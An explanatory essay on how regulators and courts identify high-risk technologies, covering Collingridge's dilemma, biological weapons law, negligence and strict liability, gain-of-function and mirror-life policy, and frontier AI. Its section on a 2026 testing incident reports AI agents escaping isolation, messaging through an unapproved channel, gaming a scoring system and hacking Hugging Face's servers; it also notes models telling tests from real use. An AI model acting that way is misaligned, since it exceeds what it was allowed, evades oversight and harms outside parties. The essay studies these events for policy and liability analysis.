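# Identifying high-risk technologies before harm occurs: biological weapons and advanced AI

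## Why regulators try to act before harm occurs

Governments regulate most technologies after accidents, illness or pollution have revealed the dangers. They write special safety rules earlier for a few technologies because experts fear harm on a scale that has not yet occurred. These include research on dangerous pathogens, which could contribute to biological weapons, and, more recently, the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Identifying high-risk technologies means deciding which ones belong in this small group, and on what grounds.

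Regulation usually follows harm, as it did with cars. *Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016) describes how manufacturers put millions of dirty cars on the road before anyone began to clean them up. As the number of cars grew, opponents of regulation found the harm harder to deny, engineers found cheaper remedies, and the rules caught up. Parson considers this a rough success, but says that catching up works only if the damage does not arrive as a sudden collapse or become irreversible. The case for early rules begins with technologies that may cause sudden or irreversible damage.

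### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge set out the standard version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about or can foresee them and are able to change the technology. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, describes Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could have predicted leaded petrol or city smog. Decades later, everyone could see the effects, but change had become, in Collingridge's words, "costly and slow". Technologies become interdependent, so changing one means changing many, and people whose income depends on them resist.

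Collingridge did not think that better forecasting would help. He argued that people who decide early cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone weigh them. He advised them to prefer decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to undo. Croy objects that keeping a technology correctable costs money, and that nobody can judge how much to spend without some forecast of the errors to come. An engineer in 1908 who had no idea that cars would pollute the air could not have budgeted for air monitoring.

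Croy responds to the dilemma by treating prediction as a matter of degree. The consequences of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908. Parson reaches a similar view from the history of environmental law, arguing that new technologies often do harm through familiar mechanisms. Chemists, for instance, can say a good deal about the exhaust of an engine that nobody has built yet. The long, bitter delays came where the mechanism was new, as when chemists discovered in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons, then in wide use, could destroy the ozone layer. On this evidence, the dilemma is real, but its severity depends largely on how well people can foresee a particular harm.

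Collingridge's concern about acting early was that regulators would not know what to change. In more recent versions of his dilemma, they may change the wrong thing and then be stuck with it, since rules can become as hard to remove as technologies. The OECD's *Emerging technology governance* (2023) warns that governing too early could constrain a technology too much, while governing late can be expensive or impossible. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes an "evidence dilemma" for AI. Capabilities advance quickly and evidence about risks comes slowly, so policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait may leave society exposed.

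### When waiting costs more than it teaches

The reason for regulators to wait is to learn more before they act. That is a good reason if society can bear the harm done in the meantime and if waiting produces knowledge. Both assumptions are doubtful for rare catastrophes.

Suppose a hypothetical technology has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing an epidemic that kills ten million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, or about 50,000 over a five-year wait. But there is about a 99.5% chance that no epidemic occurs in those five years, which is also what would happen if the technology were harmless. The regulator would then have run a large risk and learned almost nothing. Parson notes this difficulty in nuclear power, where severe failures are so rare that most people who run the plants will never see one. Airlines can learn from frequent minor failures, which they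 track closely. Regulators can't learn this way from a technology whose first serious failure might also be its worst.

Irreversibility is a separate problem from the size of a harm. Nobody can gather up a contagious organism once it is spreading, and Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall an open-weight AI model, whose developer has published the trained parameters for anyone to download. By Collingridge's test, releasing either one is close to the least correctable decision available, whereas a government can lift a temporary hold on a release. But restrictions can also do permanent damage, as when a patient dies while a badly drawn rule holds up a vaccine. This is one reason why the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of full certainty should not delay protection, remains in dispute.

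Parson accepts some excessive control where the stakes are high and waiting is unsafe. He wants such rules to be easy to tighten or loosen as knowledge improves, and he would let technical bodies decide part of what the rules cover. He concedes that this shifts authority from elected lawmakers towards experts.

### Biological weapons and frontier AI models

A biological weapon uses a disease-causing organism, such as a bacterium or virus, or a toxin to harm people, animals or plants. A toxin is a poison that a living thing produces or that chemists synthesise. According to a lexicon that the United Nations legal library quotes, toxins cannot reproduce, so they affect only those exposed to them. Some living agents spread from person to person, so an outbreak can go far beyond the original target.

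The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited only the use of biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, also covers the steps that come before use. Its parties agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain such weapons, to destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful purposes, and not to help anyone else obtain them. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists 189 states as parties and describes the Convention as the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. The Convention also gives its parties the right to exchange equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes.

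PreventionWeb's hazard profile *Biological Agents* explains that no purely scientific definition of the prohibited items exists, because biological material can serve both peaceful and hostile ends. The treaty therefore defines what it bans by purpose instead of listing forbidden substances. Governments and the Australia Group, through which exporting countries coordinate their controls, keep indicative lists of agents for the narrower purpose of controlling trade.

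A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Developers train it by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until it handles its training data well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. The trained model can draft a letter, write software or answer questions about biology. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, so few organisations can afford it.

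The evidence for the severe harms that researchers fear from these models varies. Cyberattacks are the best documented. In one competition, an AI agent, a system that acts with little human oversight, identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups associated with states already use AI in their operations. The evidence that models could help people develop weapons is less direct. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. This is weaker evidence than a demonstration that the models would help, but it may be the best evidence a developer has when deciding whether to release a model.

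The least settled fear is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that AI systems then lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They also found that models were more often distinguishing tests from real use, which makes reassuring test results harder to trust.

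### Hazard, risk and uncertainty

A hazard is something that can cause harm, however unlikely that harm is. Anthrax bacteria in a locked laboratory freezer are a hazard, and so is an AI model that could write working malicious code, even if nobody has asked it to. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. The same bacteria pose a greater risk in a building with poor locks, and the same model poses a greater risk to a hospital that runs old, unpatched software. Evidence that a technology could do something terrible therefore shows that it is a hazard, but not how great the risk is.

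Sometimes experts cannot agree on the probability of an outcome, which is what this section means by uncertainty. Gain-of-function research, which gives a biological agent new or enhanced properties, is one example. In the 2010s, scientists sought to make highly lethal influenza viruses transmissible among mammals. Parson reports that some relevant experts saw a real risk of catastrophe and others disputed it. The probability may have been extremely low, or it may have been unknowable. Loss of control over AI is similarly uncertain. Regulators cannot multiply probability by harm in these cases, as in the invented epidemic, without making up the probability.

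Knowledge and tools are dual-use if they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Knowing how a virus enters human cells helps people design vaccines and could also help people design weapons. An AI system that writes useful software can also help write malware.

Targeted regulation binds only a defined set of technologies, activities or actors chosen for their risk. For example, a rule might cover only laboratories that handle certain named pathogens, or only developers who train AI models with more than a set amount of computation, which would exempt a shop's recommendation software. Because these technologies are dual use, a blanket ban would give up their benefits, but a narrow rule has to separate dangerous work from useful work that may look just like it.

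### Domain, boundary and duties

People arguing about whether to "regulate AI" or "regulate virology" often conflate three government decisions: which domain to watch, what a rule should cover within that domain, and what duties to impose on those covered.

In the 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes regulating frontier AI and names four dangers to look for: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The rules would apply above a threshold of computing power. They would require tests by qualified third parties, strong security and prompt reports of safety incidents, and the government could block a model that presents unacceptable risks. These choices can be judged separately, so a reader could agree that frontier AI deserves watching but think computing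 power is a poor marker of danger, or accept that marker but object to the power to block models.

A government that monitors the wrong domain wastes some analysts' time, but one that draws a poor boundary around what it regulates burdens harmless work or misses the dangerous kind. Parson thinks the second error is especially likely in fields with vague edges, such as AI and synthetic biology, where one name covers many different activities. He notes that legislators who tried to ban cloning defined it so poorly that researchers easily got around their definitions. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) discusses the work of the scholar Matthijs Maas, who has a related doubt about banning particular AI techniques, because they are either dual-use or do not correspond neatly to identifiable harms. He would look instead at what systems can do.

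Identifying a high-risk technology means choosing a domain and drawing a boundary around what counts as high-risk within it. Which duties to impose is a separate question, but it affects where to draw the boundary, because heavier duties make each wrong inclusion more burdensome.

### Anthropic's call for targeted regulation

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued for early rules in *The case for targeted regulation*, published in October 2024. It urged governments to act within eighteen months because the window for preventing risks was "closing fast", and cited how quickly AI models were improving as evidence. On SWE-bench, a test built from real programming problems, the best score it cited rose from 1.96% in October 2023 to 49% a year later. On the hardest section of GPQA, a set of advanced science questions, scores rose from 38.8% to 77.3% in under a year, compared with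 81.2% for human experts.

Anthropic acknowledged that, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, a frontier model still gave only a relatively small advantage over existing software and internet tools, but said the advantage was growing rapidly. The case for acting early therefore rested on a trend and on test scores that measure the feared harm only indirectly. A high score on a science test is weak evidence that a model could guide a novice through the practical work of making a weapon.

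The company wanted developers to publish their safety policies and risk evaluations, with some way to check them. It also wanted simple, narrow rules and incentives for policies that effectively prevent catastrophes. It argued for regulating models rather than uses, because consumers receive a chatbot as a fully general product and a regulator would struggle to anticipate every use. The underlying model is easiest to track because it requires so much money and scarce hardware. This makes regulating models more practical, but it does not show that the most expensive models are the most dangerous.

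Anthropic had an obvious interest in such regulation. It offered its own Responsible Scaling Policy, an internal plan that ties stronger safeguards to more capable models, as a "prototype" for regulation. A law on that pattern would require rivals to do what Anthropic was already doing. In an August letter to California's governor about SB 1047, a state AI safety bill, Anthropic (2024) wrote that legislators had adopted many of its amendments and that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. SB 1047 did not become law, and Anthropic (2025) then endorsed its successor, SB 53, which governs developers like itself. Anthropic's interest is a reason to want outside evidence for the claims about danger, and to look hardest at the proposed boundary, which decides who carries the burden. It does not make the argument wrong, and a company that asks for binding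 rules also takes on obligations itself.

Amodei's 2026 essay cites Collingridge's dilemma by name. He argues that laws written in 2023 and 2024 ran a high risk of imposing pointless requirements while missing the real dangers, so Anthropic chose to start with transparency. He now thinks the risks have arrived, and he cites the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model as the reason to move to mandatory testing. His account simplifies the history, since documents from 2024 show that Anthropic asked for more than transparency and leaned towards supporting SB 1047. Still, requiring disclosure first and adding binding duties later is a sensible answer to Collingridge, because a disclosure rule is easy to correct and gives regulators some of the knowledge they lack. But this approach works only if the evidence arrives before the harm, and Amodei worries that governments' early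 moves are at least a year out of step with the technology.

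## When a harm counts as foreseeable

Anyone who wants rules in place before a harm occurs has to argue that the harm is foreseeable. A harm is foreseeable if competent people, using the knowledge of the time, could judge that it had more than a negligible chance of occurring.

A harm counts as foreseeable only if a mechanism, an earlier case or an experiment gives a reason to expect it. We can imagine a spreadsheet program starting a war, for example, but that harm isn't foreseeable because nobody has any such reason to expect it.

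A foreseeable harm can still be improbable. Most houses never burn down, yet every builder can foresee a house fire. To count as foreseeable, a harm must exceed some minimum likelihood, and people can often agree that it does without agreeing on its probability. Estimating the probability then helps them decide how much to spend on prevention.

Judging foreseeability "on the knowledge of the time" guards against hindsight bias. Once people know the outcome, they notice the clues that pointed to it and forget the many that pointed elsewhere. Collingridge's engineer of 1908 could not have foreseen city smog, even though it looks obvious now. But the knowledge of the time includes what a competent person would have found out by checking, because otherwise a company could escape blame by not looking.

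### Negligence

Courts have long dealt with foreseeability in tort law, the branch of civil law under which people sue over injuries and damage. The usual claim is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that suits against AI companies would most likely be negligence claims. Plaintiffs would have to show that a company failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm.

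Foreseeability matters in a negligence case when a court asks whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, whether the defendant breached that duty, and whether the breach was closely enough connected to the harm (proximate cause). In judging breach, courts weigh the likelihood and size of the harm against the cost of preventing it. Suppose a $10,000 precaution would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $50 million loss. The expected loss is $50,000, so a reasonable company takes the precaution, even though the loss will almost certainly not happen. If the chance were one in 100,000, the expected loss would be $500, and the company could reasonably decline. Judges and juries rarely have such precise figures, but they make the same kind of comparison.

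Whether a harm counts as foreseeable also depends on how broadly a court describes it. It is foreseeable that an AI agent will cause some damage somewhere, but not that a particular agent will copy a particular file on a particular afternoon. Abungu (2026), writing on negligence and autonomous AI agents, discusses these "abstraction choices". He wants courts to use clear categories that favour plaintiffs when deciding whether a duty exists, and to examine the facts in detail only when deciding breach and proximate cause, so that liability does not spread too far.

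Developers can foresee some harms from an AI system even if they cannot predict exactly what it will do. The owner of a bad-tempered dog can foresee a bite without knowing whom the dog will bite or when. Similarly, developers who know that a system often behaves in ways they did not intend can foresee unintended behaviour, and they can take precautions that work against many forms of it. Many scholars think that the unpredictability of AI systems makes existing liability law inadequate, but Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI disrupts the law much less than they assume.

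### Abnormally dangerous activities

For a few activities, careful defendants have to pay too. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite may be liable for the damage even after taking every reasonable precaution. Lawyers call this strict liability. US courts often look for the test in the Restatements, summaries of judge-made law that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes. Section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, reprints, gives courts six factors to consider:

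1. whether there is a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or belongings;
2. how likely it is that the resulting harm will be great;
3. whether reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk;
4. how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage;
5. whether the activity is inappropriate to the place where it happens;
6. how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The Restatement (Third) replaced this list with a shorter test. Under Section 20, as reproduced by Lewis & Clark Law School, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and creates "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Simmons (2009) notes that the drafters deliberately dropped the community-value factor, so a defendant can no longer argue that the activity's value to the community outweighs its dangers.

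Strict liability therefore still requires foreseeability. The plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness, but must show that the risk was foreseeable and that reasonable care would not have reduced it to an ordinary level. Few activities meet this test, because judges usually conclude that reasonable care would have been enough. A committee of the Illinois Courts cites a 1989 federal ruling that even manufacturing PCBs, a family of toxic industrial chemicals, was not abnormally dangerous.

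### Weil's argument about AI development

The American law professor Gabriel Weil wants some AI development added to this short list, which includes blasting. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that most of the harm he expects from AI would come from catastrophes so large that no company could compensate the victims, so the threat of a lawsuit gives developers too little reason to avoid them. As one remedy, he suggests in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that courts treat training and deploying AI systems with "unpredictable and uncontrollable properties" as abnormally dangerous, or that state legislatures direct courts to apply strict liability to specified AI harms. *Your AI Breaks It?*, which Weil wrote for a general audience, compares frontier AI development to blasting and to keeping a pet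 tiger.

Advanced AI meets the Section 20 test only if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm, much of that risk remains even with reasonable care, and the activity is uncommon.

Foreseeability depends on the type of harm. The evidence for cyberattacks is much stronger than the evidence for loss of control, so a court could accept that a cyberattack on a hospital is a foreseeable result of releasing a model and still regard human extinction as speculative. Section 20 also covers only physical harm, so stolen passwords and copied code would probably not qualify on their own.

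The claim about reasonable care is harder to establish. Weil bases it on the argument that developers build systems whose behaviour they can't fully predict or control. Critics can answer that developers could test for longer, isolate their systems better or hold a dangerous model back. Holding a model back is a weak answer because the test concerns the danger that remains when people carry on the activity carefully. A blaster could also avoid all damage by not blasting. Better testing and isolation are stronger answers, and they mean that evidence for a negligence claim can weaken a strict liability claim. If a company ignored an alarm, its victim has a good negligence claim, but the ignored alarm also suggests that ordinary care would have prevented the harm, which makes it harder to call the activity abnormally dangerous.

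Whether AI development is common depends on how a court describes it. Millions of people use chatbots, but only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Weil can argue that the dangerous activity is training and deployment, just as the dangerous activity in blasting is the explosion and not the later use of the road. A developer can compare itself with an electricity company, since few firms run power lines but almost every building depends on them. Shavell (2024) would drop the requirement that an activity be uncommon, which he calls a serious policy mistake because it exempts every common dangerous activity from strict liability. His argument supports changing the law, but a plaintiff today still has to meet the requirement wherever judges follow the Restatement.

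Even strict liability would not close the gap that Weil starts from, since a bankrupt company cannot pay for a catastrophe. He therefore proposes adding punitive damages to compensation in smaller cases, to charge developers for the catastrophes they risked. If a system causes a $10 million accident, and running it also carried a one-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the expected cost of the disaster is $100 million, and a court could add roughly that amount to the damages. But the calculation depends on a probability that experts dispute, and a jury that put the chance at one in 1,000 would arrive at $1 billion.

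Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main basis for AI liability, partly because it is flexible and accounts for the benefits that risky activities bring to other people. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model does to strangers but cannot charge them for all the good it does, so it may hold back something useful. With two co-authors, Ramakrishnan has also argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators act. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the core policy problem of frontier AI.

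Weil's case is weakest for AI development as a whole, which includes much harmless work. It is stronger for a narrower activity, such as running highly capable agents with reduced safeguards, because the danger is easier to specify and few companies do this. The general idea has gained some support because of the events of 2026. Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* uses the older legal term, "ultrahazardous", for the same category.

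### "Non-trivial likelihood" in biology

Courts usually apply these tests after an injury, but a funding agency has to decide before an experiment starts. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which mainly restricts federal funding, explicitly defines when research "has the potential" for an outcome. It does if people with relevant scientific expertise would generally expect that outcome "with a non-trivial likelihood", even if they are not confident that it will happen. Outcomes they would consider technically possible but highly unlikely do not count.

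The previous policy, from 2024, defined "reasonably anticipated" in almost the same words, so federal guidance on that phrase is a good clue to what this definition means. According to that guidance, as set out in North Dakota State University's *USG DURC/PEPP Definitions*, an outcome can have a non-trivial likelihood without being the most likely one or more than 50% likely. For example, an influenza experiment needs special review if experts expect it to weaken the virus but believe it could also make the virus spread more easily. The mere possibility of a mutation "against all reasonable expectations and prior evidence" does not trigger review, but if such a mutation occurs, the researchers must stop and report it.

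This is a workable account of foreseeability, but the 2026 policy does not apply it consistently. The government refuses to fund dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines as work that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" certain outcomes and could seriously harm society. It requires independent review of work that "could potentially" have those outcomes. The policy defines neither "substantial risk" nor "could potentially". The first phrase sounds more demanding than "non-trivial likelihood", while the second could extend to outcomes that are merely conceivable. Researchers must also halt work that "has the potential to meet" the definition of research that "could potentially" be dangerous, a test that combines two likelihoods.

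The government also gives the first judgement to the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project and has the most at stake. The investigator must decide whether the proposal meets the definitions and confirm this in writing. If it might, an institutional committee of at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest helps to analyse the risks. Potentially dangerous projects that an agency is considering funding then go to an independent federal body, whose members must cover fields from microbiology to ethics and law enforcement. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which investigators reported no concern. Specialists in a virus may know best what an experiment will do to it, but they also want the grant, and they may know little about how an outbreak spreads through a city or how someone might misuse a published result. The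 government is therefore right to bring in other fields, but most proposals never reach the wider panel.

The definition includes the word "generally" but no rule for handling disagreement among experts. Suppose ten virologists assess an experiment. Seven put the chance of a dangerous result at one in a million, and three put it at one in 50. If reviewers follow what most experts expect, they exclude the outcome. If they average the ten estimates, they get about one in 170, which is a significant risk for a possible pandemic. Under the 2024 guidance, investigators should consider the range of assessments that experts would make, but they don't have to consult anyone. They therefore shouldn't ignore the three, but the guidance doesn't specify how much weight to give them. Asking why the estimates differ is better than following the majority or averaging. The three may know of an experiment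 that the seven have not read about, or they may have misunderstood the proposal.

Scientists have objected to the policy's vagueness. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news report from *Science*, cites Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long favoured stricter oversight. He thinks the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, points out that researchers often cannot predict an experiment's result, which is why they do the experiment. The older guidance offers a partial answer: scientists test hypotheses, and a hypothesis is an expectation about what may happen. But the penalties make her worry more serious, because researchers who fail to recognise and report dangerous results, even unanticipated ones, can lose their federal funding for up to five years. An investigator who fears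 being judged in hindsight has good reason to report too much or to choose a safer subject.

### Mirror organisms

Mirror organisms are a hard case for foreseeability because nobody has made one. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" components and its proteins from "left-handed" ones, and a mirror organism would do the reverse. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, but scientists might eventually build one in a laboratory.

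In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria (Adamala et al., 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, *Science*). They reasoned that immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so would probably respond poorly to mirror bacteria. Bacteria regularly get past the skin and the gut lining, and the immune system normally clears them, but mirror bacteria might multiply instead. Mirror bacteria might also persist and spread outdoors, because many of the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check depend on molecular shape too. Antibiotics and other countermeasures could protect some people and crops, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems. Built-in safeguards would not remove the risk, because other people could repeat the work without them.

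"Confronting risks of mirror life" considers it "likely" that mirror bacteria would evade many immune defences and "very unlikely" that countermeasures would suffice, but says only that it "cannot rule out" the worst case, lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species. The first two judgements are the kind that makes a harm foreseeable. The third, taken alone, shows little more than that the harm is conceivable. It gains weight because a less extreme version, in which mirror bacteria invade only a few ecosystems, could also do irreversible damage.

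Most of the authors began as sceptics, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. People who argue against their own research deserve some extra credence, but this does not replace an experiment. The evidence is still indirect because no one can observe a mirror cell. It comes from tests on mirror molecules and knowledge of ordinary bacteria. The authors also concede that mirror bacteria would be worse at using some of the nutrients found in nature, which might limit their growth.

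Scientists disagree about what to do now, and Huxiu reports that some consider a ban premature. The long timescale supports their view. Adamala and colleagues put the ability to create mirror life at least a decade away, and *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives estimates of 10 to 50 years. Jack Szostak, one of the 38 authors on Adamala's paper, was less certain, telling that article's writer that "if there are only a few hard parts, who knows?" A drawback of waiting for direct evidence is that the most direct evidence would come from building the organism. Banning the final step would also disrupt little research while nobody can take that step, and a government could later lift the ban. Restrictions would do more harm if they reached useful work on the way there. Adamala and colleagues want no new limits on most mirror-molecule research, which may lead to longer-lasting drugs, but they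 want to stop the production of some components that would bring scientists close to making a mirror cell.

The paper called for wider debate and announced meetings planned for 2025. The US government went further in July 2026, when it added a footnote to its life-sciences policy that included the creation of mirror organisms among the outcomes for which it will not fund research. Because the ban covers work that "seeks" such an outcome, reviewers do not have to estimate whether a project would succeed, and can ask instead what would follow if it did. That is sensible for a technology that may be decades away. However, the ban applies only to federally funded work, and Huxiu reports that no government has yet legislated against mirror life.

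### The Hugging Face incident

Researchers had also worried for years that AI agents might go beyond what people had authorised them to do, and some of the evidence came early. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recalls a game-playing system from about a decade earlier that kept circling to collect the same targets instead of finishing a boat race. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. The boat's behaviour was harmless and gave no reason to expect a break-in at another company.

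In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws, with fewer safeguards than it uses for public products. Agents that were meant to work in isolation reached the internet, exchanged messages through an unapproved channel and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems.

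OpenAI invited three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents used the unapproved channel. The agents soon found a way to cheat on the test, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. OpenAI also found that attempts to cheat were a main cause, and that its training had rewarded some similar behaviour. On both accounts, reward hacking, a known problem, had become dangerous in much more capable systems.

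The parties disagree about whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. The company first called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Monroy, 2026, *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*). In November, California's attorney general sued, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleging at least 80 other incidents (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*). An event can be foreseeable even if it is unprecedented, so OpenAI's description does not refute the attorney general's.

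What OpenAI's staff knew at the time matters more. In late May an internal team saw agents using the message channel and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and Axios reports that the staff on call decided not to stop the tests. In early July OpenAI removed some of the agents' access, rebuilt the affected system and resumed testing. The attack on Hugging Face followed within days. OpenAI says that its staff did not yet understand the wider implications, and that the leaders who handled the July problem did not know about the message channel. It concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some signals could have led to an earlier response.

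That concession does not settle whether the harm was foreseeable, which also depends on how many similar alerts OpenAI staff received in those weeks that came to nothing. But the staff had seen agents cross the boundary that was supposed to contain them, and OpenAI then gave agents more hacking tasks. A competent person in their position could have expected further escapes. It is less certain that such a person would have expected an attack on an outside company. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, so most of what is public about the earlier signs comes from the company itself.

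The central claim in a separate lawsuit by a public interest law group is that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running without proper safeguards (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). A complaint contains one side's allegations, so neither lawsuit shows by itself that the attack was foreseeable.

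Minnesota Lawyer notes that if such incidents become more frequent, plaintiffs could more easily argue that they were foreseeable. Anthropic and Meta already disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during tests, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. A developer that sets capable agents difficult hacking tasks should now expect some of them to try to leave the test environment and attack outside systems. Even without knowing what route they will take, it can strengthen isolation, watch for unapproved communication and give someone the authority to stop a test when an alarm sounds.

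OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities, so more companies will soon be in this position. The lesson applies less to situations that differ from the original one. A hospital that uses an agent to schedule appointments now has reason to ask what other systems the agent can reach. It has much less reason to expect the agent to attack another company, because it has not removed the agent's safeguards or told it to look for security flaws.

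## The criteria for singling out a technology

Regulators can't decide which technologies need special rules by foreseeability alone, because people can foresee some misuse of almost anything. The arms-control scholar Jonathan Tucker gave the example of a hammer, which can be a tool or a murder weapon. Governments, scientific academies and AI companies have therefore written checklists to pick out the few technologies, or the few risks from one technology, that deserve extra attention. Five of these checklists bear directly on biology and AI. They overlap, and many of their differences come from their different purposes.

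### Five checklists and their purposes

Tucker (2010), in *Double-Edged Innovations*, a report for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, set out to help policymakers decide which new biological and chemical technologies to govern first. He and his co-authors studied 14 technologies, from gene therapy to miniature chemical reactors. They gave each one a score for the risk of misuse and a separate score for governability, meaning how well rules could control it. The risk score has four parts:

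- ease of misuse, which depends on how much expertise people need, including "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that nobody can pick up from written instructions alone;
- accessibility, or whether people can buy the technology and afford it;
- magnitude of potential harm, counted in deaths, injuries, economic costs and social disruption;
- imminence, or how soon a malicious person could exploit the technology.

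Governability depends on five factors. A technology is easier to control if it consists of hardware rather than information, advances slowly, and involves few scientific disciplines and few countries. The fifth factor is maturity. Tucker thought governments had the best chance of controlling a technology in its early commercial stage, when they know enough to judge the risk and can still act on it.

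Assessors rate each part HIGH, MEDIUM or LOW and average the ratings. If the risk is LOW, they only monitor the technology. If it is higher, the measures they consider depend on governability. They consider mainly education and codes of conduct when governability is LOW, may add voluntary guidelines when it is MEDIUM, and consider binding law only when it is HIGH. They then use a cost-benefit analysis to choose the final set of measures. Tucker's 2012 book *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* uses the same nine parts.

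In 2018, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a framework for synthetic biology, the redesign of living things for new purposes. The Department of Defense and other agencies had asked them to find the field's vulnerabilities and say when new ones might appear. *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies*, a 2024 article by DiEuliis, Imperiale and Berger, lists the framework's four factors: usability of the technology, usability as a weapon, requirements of actors, and potential for mitigation. The Academies used these factors to rank types of work by relative concern. They put recreating known viruses and making existing microbes more dangerous near the top, and spreading engineered genes through human populations at the bottom.

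A technology can become easier to use without becoming a better weapon. DiEuliis and colleagues apply the framework to the microbes that live in the human gut. Scientists have learned a great deal about altering these microbes since 2018, which has made the technology more usable. But most treatments require consistently high doses and their effects last two weeks at best, so the barrier to using the technology as a weapon may remain.

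The European Commission issued its October 2023 recommendation on critical technology areas for economic security reasons, and wanted member states to help assess risks such as sensitive technology leaking to rivals. It picked out four of ten listed areas as the most sensitive: advanced semiconductors, AI, quantum technologies and biotechnologies. Its criteria were how far a technology enables or transforms other activities, whether it could serve both civil and military ends, and whether someone could use it to violate human rights. A place among the four is therefore weak evidence that a technology could cause an epidemic or a serious accident.

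OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets five criteria for choosing which risks from the company's own models to track. There must be a plausible causal pathway to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant capability. The harm must be severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Net new" means that people could not cause the harm in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with tools that existed before frontier AI. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Meta uses four similar criteria but does not separately require that a risk be measurable.

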